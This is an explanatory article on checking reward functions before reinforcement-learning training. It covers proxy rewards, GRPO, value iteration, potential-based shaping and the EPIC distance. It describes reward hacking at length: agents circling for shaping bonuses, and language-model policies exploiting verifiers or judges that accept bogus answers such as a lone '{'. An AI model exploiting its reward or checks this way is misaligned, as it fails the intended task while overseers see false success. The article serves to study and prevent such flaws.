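# Checking and interpreting reward functions before training on them

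## What a reward function is and what can be checked before training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for what happened, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The rule that produces the score is the reward function. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robots in this way and, more recently, the large language models behind chat assistants. The reward function is the training procedure's only statement of the goal. If it rewards the wrong behaviour, the system therefore tends to learn that behaviour, and engineers often discover the mistake only after an expensive training run. Since the late 1990s, researchers have been looking for ways to find such mistakes before training.

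### The basic vocabulary

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a household robot with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean. At any moment the robot is in some state (where it stands, which rooms are still dirty) and takes an action (go upstairs, vacuum, wait). Its policy is the rule that picks the action or gives each action a probability. The reward function assigns each step a number based on the state, the action and the state that follows. The return is the sum of these numbers over one course of events. Suppose cleaning the attic earns 1, the bedroom 2 and the kitchen 3. A robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen then gets a return of 4.

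Designers often want early rewards to count for more than late ones. They then multiply a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If the robot cleans one room per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the order kitchen, bedroom, attic earns 3 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 5.61, and the reverse order earns 5.23. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over random outcomes. Here, an optimal policy starts with the kitchen. Without discounting, both orders earn 6 and neither is better, so interpreting a reward function requires knowing the discount factor.

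These terms also apply to a language model, though a little awkwardly. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next word fragment, and the policy is the model itself. Usually the model gets a single reward for the finished output, so the return is equal to that reward.

Designers can rarely write down the true reward, which would express everything they want, so they train on a proxy reward instead. Suppose all three rooms matter equally but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. Training on the proxy can therefore move the robot from the better behaviour to the worse. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its proxy reward through behaviour that fails the intended task. A proxy that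 counts both the attic and the bedroom is safer. The robot may still leave the kitchen dirty, but it can never raise its proxy reward by doing worse overall.

In a less obvious example from Skalse and colleagues, the proxy gives a reward of 1 for every room. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, no hacking is possible. If the kitchen's true value is 3, the proxy favours the attic and bedroom together, whose true value is 2.5, over the kitchen alone. The proxy is the same in both cases and only the owner's preferences differ, so inspecting the proxy would not reveal the difference.

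### Where rewards come from

Some reward functions are specified, meaning a person wrote the rule by hand. Others are learned, meaning an algorithm fits them to examples of what people or other models prefer. When a learned reward function is a neural network that scores outputs, researchers call it a reward model. A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects an output, and that decision determines the reward.

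One project can use all of these. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a reasoning model partly with two verifiers, a rule that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer and a compiler that runs submitted code against prepared tests. A hand-written format reward gave the model credit for placing its reasoning between designated tags, and another reward gave credit for the share of words in the target language, because the model had begun to mix languages. DeepSeek found that the language reward slightly lowered performance but kept it because readers preferred the result. For helpfulness, which no rule can decide, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another language model supplied the preferences, judging each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected answers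 comparable in length so that the reward model would not learn to favor long ones.

DeepSeek limited its use of the learned rewards. It did not use them for reasoning tasks because it had observed that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. In the last training stage, which ran for 1,700 steps, it used preference-based rewards only for the final 400.

Verifiers seem more reliable than learned rewards, but papers differ on how reliable they are. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes the verifier in mathematics and code as exact, while *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) treats programmatic verifiers in general as imperfect proxies for correctness. The second description seems safer. A comparison of final answers is exact about the final answer, but it also passes a right number reached by bad reasoning. Where no rule can compare two answers, developers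 often use a language model as the judge, which brings back the weaknesses of a learned reward. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, report that such judges can accept a lone "{", or just the words "Thought process:", as the correct solution to a mathematics problem.

### How training strengthens what scores well

Policy-gradient methods are the usual way to train a language model on a reward. The current policy produces a batch of outputs, and the reward function scores them. The method then adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs that scored better than expected become more probable and the rest become less probable. The difference between an output's score and the expected score is called its advantage. Training doesn't directly reinforce behaviour that the policy never samples, even if the reward function would score it highly.

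Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes the expected score from the outputs themselves. For each prompt the policy writes a group of outputs, and output i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy, and often adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

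DeepSeek-R1's training used groups of 16 outputs. If a verifier gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and accepts half the group, the accepted outputs get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If it accepts only one, that output gets about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. If it accepts all or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The training procedure in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) excludes such groups and waits until it has enough informative ones. The advantage is the same whether an accepted output solved the problem or exploited a flaw in the verifier, so a single exploit gets the full +3.9 if every genuine attempt in its group fails.

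### Why a bad result after training is hard to read

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) gives two reasons not to rely on testing a reward function by training a policy on it and looking at the result. First, training can take a lot of compute, which makes it slow to compare several candidate rewards. Second, if the trained policy behaves badly, it is unclear whether the reward function or the training procedure is at fault. For example, if a robot never cleans the kitchen, its reward function may leave out the kitchen, or the reward may be sound but the learning algorithm failed to teach the robot to get there.

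Training on a reward function can take more compute than people expect. The first DeepSeek-R1 model trained for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, or about 5.3 million outputs, many of them long.

A good training result is also ambiguous, because a weak run may miss a loophole that a stronger run on the same reward will find. Skalse and colleagues point out that learning algorithms often settle on policies that are far from optimal, and that better optimization can then change behaviour abruptly. Their example is Half-Cheetah, a simulated running creature. A later, stronger search found a cartwheeling gait that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

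In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for formal documentation of how designers evaluate their rewards and found none. They write that, anecdotally, designers train a policy, judge it by eye and consider what in the reward might have caused any bad behaviour, which can become trial-and-error reward design. They propose examining the reward independently of any learning algorithm instead.

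### Four kinds of check, by what they need

The simplest checks need only the reward function. The checker reads it, plots it, or feeds it chosen inputs and examines the outputs. Jenner and Gleave's method, which only needs to be able to evaluate the reward, searches for a simpler reward that ranks policies the same way. For instance, it removes any potential shaping, a kind of added term that leaves the ranking unchanged. Sending a language-model judge a list of known wrong answers is also a check on the reward alone. Such checks can show what a reward responds to. Whether that response is a flaw depends on what somebody wants, as with the robot whose proxy reward undervalued the kitchen, so a person has to make that judgment when examining the results.

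A checker who also has a model of the environment, meaning a description of which states follow from which actions, can compute the optimal policy and see what it does. If the designer does not want that behaviour, the checker has found an unintended optimum in the reward function without training anything. This method gives exact answers, but it only works for small environments. Backgammon, with around 10²⁰ states, is already too large to solve outright.

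Another group of checks compares the reward with people's judgements. If people agree that one sequence of events is better than another, such as a slow drive that arrives and a fast one that crashes, the return should rank the two the same way. These checks don't require a model of the environment, but someone has to choose which cases to compare, and the checks will miss flaws in cases nobody thought of.

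Last, the checker needs samples from the starting policy, which is the model before training on the reward in question. These show which mistakes the model already makes and how often, and the checker can see which of them the reward function would reward. This suits policy-gradient training, which can only strengthen what the policy samples. Sampling also takes little compute compared with training. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 samples from each starting policy, about 5% as many as one of their training runs produced. But behaviour that first appears halfway through training will be absent or very rare in the samples.

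### Hits, false alarms and misses

A check produces flags, which are claims made before training that the reward function scores a particular behaviour too highly. A flag has caught a real flaw if training on the unrepaired reward makes that behaviour more common and this lowers the true reward. Any suspected flaw therefore has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the check flags it and whether it proves real in training.

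| | Training on the reward produces the harm | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| The check flagged the behaviour | Hit (a confirmed flag) | False alarm |
| The check did not flag it | Miss | Correct pass |

A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs of a given kind that it accepts. A high rate is a reason to raise a flag. This rate differs from the check's own false-alarm rate, which depends on what happens during training.

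Researchers disagree about whether training amplifies a verifier's errors. *Wrong the Same Way* describes two accounts, one in which the trained policy inherits the false positives it started with and another in which training amplifies them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in which both seem possible. Its criterion for reward hacking is that the verifier's acceptance rises while correctness falls between two points in training. The policy produced hacks from the start under all three starting conditions. Correctness fell throughout under one condition while acceptance rose, and began to fall only later under another. Under the third, acceptance and correctness rose together for the whole recorded period, so a check that flagged the hacks would have correctly detected them but wrongly suggested that they were harmful, at least during that period.

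How much harm counts as reward hacking is partly a choice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition of reward hacking needs a threshold on the true reward, and notes that little work exists on where to set it. Lyu and colleagues set their threshold in advance. Every ten steps, their policy answered 100 problems twice. They counted a pattern of bogus answer as exploited once the share of outputs that showed the pattern, were wrong and were still accepted was at least five percentage points above its starting level at two evaluations in a row. A stricter threshold, or a run longer than their 300 steps, could turn some false alarms into hits or the reverse.

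A weakness flagged before training can also be exploited in one run and not in another. Lyu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues in which a small language model, used as the judge, accepted bogus answers at high rates in tests, but the policy never exploited it. The policy did exploit a more accurate judge built from the same model. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own policies, the policy exploited the first judge in one of three runs on hard problems. All three runs used the same judge, with the same weaknesses, but started from different policies.

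When a check flags a flaw and the designer repairs the reward before training, nobody learns whether training would have exploited the flaw, so confirmed hits are scarcer than they should be. Confirming a hit requires an experimenter willing to train on a suspect reward and a second measure of success that the policy never trains on. That second measure is usually missing. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* notes that the true reward is unavailable for individual outputs, so researchers infer hacking from later evaluations, probes or anecdote. Lyu and colleagues could use a hidden answer-checker because their problems had whole-number answers, and it agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 outputs.

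All this makes the published rates hard to combine. Suppose a check flags 20 patterns, and training exploits four of them plus one that the check passed. Then 20% of the flags were hits, and the check caught 80% of the exploited flaws, but the average of the two, 50%, measures nothing. Published rates are even harder to combine because they count different things. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of 19 publications on autonomous driving used reward shaping (extra reward meant to guide learning), which counts flags in published rewards. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which training led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings, which counts harms from proxies that the researchers had built for the purpose. Pooling the two as 18 out of 28 would be meaningless. Even a single experiment can yield very different rates. Lyu and colleagues planted 14 bogus patterns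 in the starting policy across 33 runs. At least one pattern was exploited in 12 runs (36%), but only 14 of the 462 combinations of run and pattern (3%) were exploited. Neither figure would include an exploit outside those 14 patterns.

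## Solving small environments to find unintended optima, 1998–2018

### A bicycle and a boat that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. An untrained rider almost never reaches a distant goal by accident, so in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Part of each circle led towards the goal, so the agent earned reward on every lap.

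Klassen reduces the problem to a chain of four positions and a goal. The reward is −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and then back. Going straight to the goal from the far end earns 106, but without discounting or a time limit, moving back and forth eventually earns more.

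OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark on that assumption. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

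DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, while OpenAI describes them as the game's own score. The difference matters to a checker, who can examine the points by themselves if they were added to a known true reward, such as finishing quickly. If the points are the whole reward, the checker has to work out which behaviour they make optimal and ask whether anyone wants it.

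### Computing the optimal policy exactly

In both cases the designers learned of the flaw from a trained agent. A model with a handful of positions could have exposed it earlier. Value iteration is a standard way to compute the optimal policy of such a model. It works with the value of each state, which is the highest expected return that any policy can collect from that state onwards. The values obey Bellman's equation:

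V(s) = the largest, over all actions a, of the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)

Here R is the reward function, and the average is over the next states s′ that action a may lead to. The value of a state is the reward for the best next step plus the discounted value of the state that step leads to. The values are unknown at the start, so the procedure builds them up in rounds.

1. List the states, the actions and the probability of each next state, and mark where an episode ends. An ended episode has a value of 0.
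2. Give every other state a value of 0 as well, to start with.
3. For each state, work out the reward plus discounted next value for every action, using the values from the previous round. Keep the largest result as the state's new value.
4. Repeat step 3 until the values barely change. With a discount factor below 1 they always settle, because each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.
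5. In each state, choose the action with the largest result. Run this policy from the usual starting state and look at what it does.

Suppose a robot moves one cell at a time along a row of four cells, A, B, C and G. The designer wants it to reach G, which pays 10 and ends the episode. As encouragement, the designer also pays 2 for entering B, and forgets to limit the payment to the first visit. The discount factor is 0.9. Value iteration gives these values:

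| Round | A | B | C | Best move from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 | to G |
| 2 | 2.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 | to G |
| 3 | 10.10 | 9.00 | 10.10 | to B |
| 4 | 10.10 | 9.09 | 10.10 | to B |
| Final values | 10.53 | 9.47 | 10.53 | to B |

In the first two rounds, the best move from C is straight into G. The third round covers three moves, which makes a detour worthwhile. The robot can step back into B for 2, return to C, and then enter G, which earns 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1 instead of 10. Later rounds add more detours, and in the final policy the robot never enters G, even if it starts in the cell next to G.

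A short calculation confirms this. From B, circling forever earns

2γ + 2γ³ + 2γ⁵ + … = 2γ ÷ (1 − γ²),

which is 9.47 at a discount factor of 0.9. Walking to G earns 10γ, or 9. The two are equal when 1 − γ² = 0.2, so the switch comes at γ = √0.8, or about 0.894.

| Discount factor | Circling forever, from B | Walking to G, from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.44 | 8.00 |
| 0.89 | 8.56 | 8.90 |
| 0.90 | 9.47 | 9.00 |
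| 0.99 | 99.50 | 9.90 |

A designer who checked this reward with a discount factor of 0.89 would see the robot walk straight to the goal. If someone later raised the discount factor to 0.99 to make the robot plan further ahead, circling would be worth ten times as much as finishing, even though the reward function was unchanged.

The rule for ending an episode matters just as much. With a limit of two or three moves, a robot that starts at B goes directly to G. With a limit of four, it makes one detour first, for a return of 9.09. With a limit of several hundred, it circles until it has just enough time left to reach G. If G gives a reward of 10 on every entry without ending the episode, the robot ignores B and steps in and out of G forever, for a return of 47.4 starting from B. Whether that counts as success depends on why the designer wanted the robot at G.

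So a checker has to examine the reward, the discount factor and the ending rule together. In their sanity checks for autonomous driving, Knox and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if a publication leaves out the reward function, the discount factor, the termination conditions or the duration of a time step. The duration of a time step can change the optimum too. Suppose engineers double the robot's control rate, so that each move takes two time steps, but leave the discount factor at 0.9 per step. Each move now multiplies the weight of later rewards by 0.81, which is below the switching point, so the robot walks to the goal.

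### Bonuses that cannot change the optimal policy

Designers add bonuses like the one at B because a single reward at the end of a long task is hard to learn from. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Their answer uses a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, much as a map assigns each place a height. For a step from state s to state s′, the added reward is

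F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem is that a policy is optimal for R + F if and only if it is optimal for R. It holds for every reward function R, every set of transition probabilities, and every Φ that meets one condition on end states.

The proof in Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra rewards along one course of events s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

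The term γΦ(s₁) occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. So does every later term except the last, which leaves

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

In an episode that never ends, the first part goes to zero as N grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In an episode that ends, the first part is zero if the end state has a potential of 0. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent did. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's expected return from s₀ by the same amount and doesn't change the policies' ranking.

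Klassen's slides derive the same result from Bellman's equation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides turns the equation for R into the equation for R + F, with V(s) − Φ(s) in place of V(s). Every policy's value shifts by the same Φ(s), so a policy that falls 0.1 short of the optimum under the shaped reward also falls 0.1 short under the original. This is useful because training rarely reaches an exact optimum.

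To repair the four-cell example, give B a potential of 2 ÷ 0.9, or 2.22, and every other cell a potential of 0. Entering B still pays 0.9 × 2.22 = 2, but leaving B now costs 2.22. The values become:

| Cell | Reward at G only | Plus 2 for every entry to B | Plus the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.10 | 10.53 | 8.10 |
| B | 9.00 | 9.47 | 6.78 |
| C | 10.00 | 10.53 | 10.00 |
| Best move from C | to G | to B | to G |

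The last column differs from the first only at B, and there by exactly 2.22.

A penalty of 2 for leaving B would not quite cancel the bonus. The penalty comes one step after the bonus, so it is discounted, and each lap from C would still earn 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2. Circling forever would then be worth 1.05, which is less than a goal worth 10 but more than a goal worth 1.

The bicycle chain works the same way. Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, so a step forward adds 3 to the reward and a step back subtracts 3. One step forward and one back give a total reward of −2, the same as without a bonus.

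The condition on end states is easy to overlook. In Grześ's counterexample, an agent can finish in either of two states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a starting state with a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for entering the first state and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so the agent wrongly chooses the first at any discount factor γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping bonus on the final step, but he found that this only moves the problem back a step, because the states just before the two end states can have potentials that differ just as much. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops solves the problem.

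Many training runs cut every episode off after a fixed number of steps. The state the agent is in at the cutoff then counts as an end state, and its potential has to be zero for that episode. Otherwise the robot in the repaired example could enter B on its last permitted move and keep the reward of 2 without receiving the penalty for leaving.

Within these limits, the designer can guess at the potential. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the value function, because the shaped values would then all be zero and learning would be easy. A designer who knew the value function would hardly need to train, so in practice the potential is an estimate of it. A poor estimate may slow learning, but it can't make the wrong policy optimal. In one of Klassen's gridworlds, each step gives a reward of -1, and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction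 otherwise. The distance to the goal divided by 0.8 is roughly the number of steps left, so the negative of that is a reasonable potential.

Some learning algorithms keep a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that such a learner makes the same updates whether it receives a potential-based bonus or receives no bonus but starts with the potential as its initial estimates. The bonus is harmless because it acts as a first guess, which the learner corrects with experience.

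Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't rule out that a bonus lacking the potential-based form will make the wrong actions optimal. A bonus that fails this check can still be harmless in a particular environment. The original bonus at B fails it at every discount factor but only does harm above 0.894, so flagging it in a project with a discount factor of 0.8 would be a false alarm.

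Knox and colleagues first check whether a reward function includes shaping, meaning guidance on how to behave. If it does, they check whether the designers used a method known to be safe or have a persuasive argument that their shaping is safe. For example, one published driving reward penalizes changing lanes, which they point out would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. They also warn that shaping can look successful because it speeds up learning, even though it lowers the best performance the agent can reach.

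### Looking for loops that pay

The bicycle, the boat and the robot all went round in circles, which suggests a quicker test than solving the whole environment. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), in tasks without discounting the added rewards must sum to zero around every loop of states. In Klassen's chain, the original bonus fails because it sums to 3 over a step forward and a step back, while the repaired bonus sums to 3 − 3 = 0 and passes.

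With discounting, the sum around a loop is no longer the right test, because even a potential-based bonus can have a nonzero loop sum. The test is instead whether every infinite path from a given state collects the same discounted total bonus, counting zeros after an episode ends. If so, call the total from each state −Φ(s). This total must equal the bonus for the first step plus γ times the total from the next state, so −Φ(s) = F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′), which is the potential formula rearranged. The bonus at B fails this test because, starting from C, the robot collects no bonus if it enters G and a total of 10.53 if it circles.

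Both versions require the checker to separate the bonus from the true reward. When the two can't be separated, as with the boat's score, the checker can still check whether any loop earns a positive total under the whole reward. If there is no discounting and no time limit, repeating such a loop enough times will earn more than any fixed reward for finishing. If the outcome of every action is certain, standard shortest-path algorithms can find these loops quickly, even in a model with many thousands of states.

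With discounting, a positive loop is only a reason to look closer. The loop through B earns 2 per lap at every discount factor, but at 0.8 the optimal policy does not follow it. The test would also flag loops that are part of the intended task, such as a patrolling robot earning reward on every round.

### Gridworlds as test cases, and rewards with a guarantee

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind built a set of small grid environments. Each has a reward function that the agent sees and a separate performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designer wants. One environment is a miniature boat race in which the agent can collect reward by stepping back and forth over the same checkpoint. The researchers trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the environments satisfactorily. They tested trained agents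 rather than exact solutions, but environments this small also let a checker compute the optimal policy and so determine whether a failure comes from the reward function or the learning algorithm.

Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), used exact solutions to build rewards. They start from a reward function that pays only at the goal, which is correct but slow to learn from, and compute its optimal policies. From these they pick one or more target policies. They then search for a new reward function that satisfies a condition in every state s:

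Q(s, target action) ≥ Q(s, a) + δ(s), for every action a that was not optimal originally.

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then following the target policy, under the new reward. The margin δ(s) is the gap between the best action and the next best under the original reward. According to Devidze and colleagues' analysis, every policy that is optimal for the new reward is then optimal for the original one. The reverse need not hold, since the new reward may favour some of the original optimal policies over others. Potential shaping keeps all the original optimal policies optimal, but it usually assigns a number to nearly every state, which makes the reward hard to read. Devidze and colleagues give up part of this guarantee to limit the number of rewarded states. Among the rewards that qualify, they choose the one that makes good actions stand out soonest.

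They tested this on a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms, with a goal worth 10, a discount factor of 0.95 and a 10% chance that a move goes astray. For comparison, they wrote a reward by hand. They chose five important cells, rating room entrances highly, and gave +1 for an optimal action there and −1 for any other. Over 40 training runs this reward led to suboptimal behaviour, even though it gave +1 only for correct moves. They attributed this to the kind of "reward bugs" known since the bicycle example. That explanation is plausible, because an agent that keeps returning to such a cell to repeat the correct move can collect +1 every second step. If no move goes astray, this is worth about 10.3 over endless play, slightly more than the goal. The reward that their method designed for the same five cells avoided the problem.

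The guarantee is relative to the original reward. If that reward already pays for the wrong thing, the method will faithfully preserve the mistake.

### What a small model leaves out

Solving a model exactly won't reveal a flaw that depends on something the model leaves out. In the boat race, for example, if the model permanently removes each target once the boat hits it, the boat can collect only three rewards in the lagoon, and the optimal policy may well be to finish the race. The loop appears only if the model tracks which targets are present and lets them return.

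Records of this kind multiply the number of states. Three targets that can each be present or absent multiply it by 8, and thirty would multiply it by more than a billion. Klassen describes a milder case, a gridworld where the agent has to pick up numbered flags in order, so each state must include both the agent's position and the flags collected so far. The checker therefore has a strong reason to leave something out, but has to guess what is safe to omit before knowing where the flaw is. Complete enumeration stayed practical for problems that are already small, such as the authorization policies (rules about who may access what) described in a later section on work from 2026.

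Leaving actions out of the model also hides flaws in the reward. If the model of the four-cell row only allows moves to the right, the robot always reaches G, and the reward passes at every discount factor. People listing actions tend to think of the ones that serve the task, so they may leave out turning round next to the goal. The computed policy is optimal for the listed actions, so this method avoids the problem of weak training runs that miss a loophole. But it cannot reveal loopholes that require actions only a more capable agent would have, a problem that later experiments studied directly.

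A calculation can also miss an unintended optimum by stopping too soon. Grześ notes that value iteration normally extends its horizon by one step each round, and that sometimes only short horizons are feasible in large problems. In the four-cell example, a checker who stopped after two rounds would have seen a robot beside the goal walk straight into it. The unintended optimum appeared in the third round, by a margin of 0.1.

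Merging similar states into groups is the usual way to shrink a large environment. Devidze and colleagues did this for a task on a continuous line, where the agent has to pick up a key near one end and carry it to the other. They divided the line into 20 segments, with and without the key, solved the resulting 40-state model and transferred the reward they designed on it to the full task. The agent could not learn the task from the original reward and did much better with the designed one. With grouping, they guarantee only nearly optimal behaviour, and only if the groups meet certain structural conditions, because the grouped model averages the rewards within each group. If one position in a hundred mistakenly gives a reward of 5 and the rest give none, the group's reward is 0.05, and solving the small environment may miss a loop that would be optimal in the full one.

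Exact solving can also flag an unintended optimum that training would never reach. The optimal policy for the four-cell row circles forever, but it earns only 9.47, compared with 9 for walking to the goal, and a learner that finds the goal early may never discover the difference. The bicycle and boat examples don't show how often this happens. Exact solving would have predicted both loops, but nobody had tried it, and people know about them only because training found them. When training doesn't reach an unintended optimum, there is no such record of it.

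## Removing shaping so that a reward can be read and compared, 2020–2024

Most tasks are too large to solve exactly, so anyone checking a reward function has to study the function itself. Plotting it can mislead, because infinitely many reward functions rank all policies in the same order. For example, adding potential shaping or multiplying every reward by 3 changes the function but not the ranking. If the potential is large, the plot mostly shows the potential rather than the goal.

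A learned reward may contain shaping that nobody chose. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that even unlimited human comparisons of complete trajectories do not determine the potential, except that it must have the same value in every starting state. An algorithm that fits a reward to those comparisons may therefore produce one shaped by any potential that meets this condition.

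The numerical difference between two rewards doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values greatly but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards with similar values that rank policies in opposite orders. Comparing policies trained on each reward can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who ranks three outcomes and a learned reward that gets the best one right but swaps the other two. An agent trained on the learned reward picks the best outcome, so the error goes unnoticed. If that outcome later becomes unreachable, the agent picks the one the user ranked worst.

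### EPIC: cancel the shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance between rewards called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). They treat R₁ and R₂ as equivalent if some positive number λ and some potential Φ satisfy

R₂(s, a, s′) = λR₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

EPIC first converts each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping:

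C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over a state S, an action A and a next state S′, all drawn independently at random.

- R(s, a, s′) is the original reward, including any γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
- γE[R(s′, A, S′)] is the discounted average reward for leaving s′. Shaping lowers this average by Φ(s′), which cancels the γΦ(s′) in the original reward.
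- −E[R(s, A, S′)] subtracts the average reward for leaving s. Shaping lowers that average by Φ(s), so subtracting it cancels the −Φ(s).
- −γE[R(S, A, S′)] is the same number for every transition. It removes what remains of the average potential.

In the row of cells A, B, C and G, any step that ends in G has a reward of 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. S and S′ are each equally likely to be any of the four cells. The step from C back to B has a reward of 0, and its canonical form is 0 + 2.25 − 2.5 − 2.25 = −2.5. Shaping the reward with potentials of 8.1, 9, 10 and 0 at A, B, C and G changes the step's reward to −1.9, but its canonical form is still −1.9 − 0.36 + 1.40 − 1.64 = −2.5.

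EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and converts it to the Pearson distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, no correlation gives 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. Scaling a reward by a positive λ doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance.

EPIC also ignores any constant added to every reward. This is correct in tasks that never end, which Gleave and colleagues assume, but wrong in the four-cell row, where entering G ends the episode. Adding 2 to the reward for every move makes wandering forever worth 20 and entering G from C worth only 12, yet the EPIC distance between the original and changed reward functions is 0.

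In a 3×3 gridworld, the EPIC distance between a sparse reward and a shaped, rescaled version that looked quite different was 0. The distance was 0.27 between two rewards that have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. When moves can slip, only one of these rewards makes it worthwhile to take a detour away from a "cliff", so EPIC detected a difference that a training run without slipping would not have shown.

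A larger test used PointMaze, in which a simulated point must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards in four ways. Two of the learned rewards came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations while training a policy alongside it. They also built a faulty reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward using transitions from random actions, an expert, or a mixture of both, and then trained policies on each reward.

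| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
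| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward went with a good policy whichever transitions the researchers used. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so a checker who watched only those policies would have passed two bad rewards. For Mirage, the choice of transitions mattered. Under random actions it looked closer to the true reward than any learned reward did, because random exploration rarely reached the spot where it was flawed. Only the mixture of expert and random behaviour exposed the flaw. The researchers knew where the flaw was when they judged which coverage was adequate, but a checker usually doesn't.

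EPIC also comes with a guarantee about regret. Suppose an agent follows the optimal policy for R₂ instead of the one for R₁. Its loss under R₁ is at most

16 × K × ‖R₁‖₂ × distance ÷ (1 − γ),

where ‖R₁‖₂ measures the size of the reward and K grows when the coverage distribution neglects transitions that the optimal policies use. The loss therefore shrinks to zero with the distance, but at ordinary distances the bound can be very loose.

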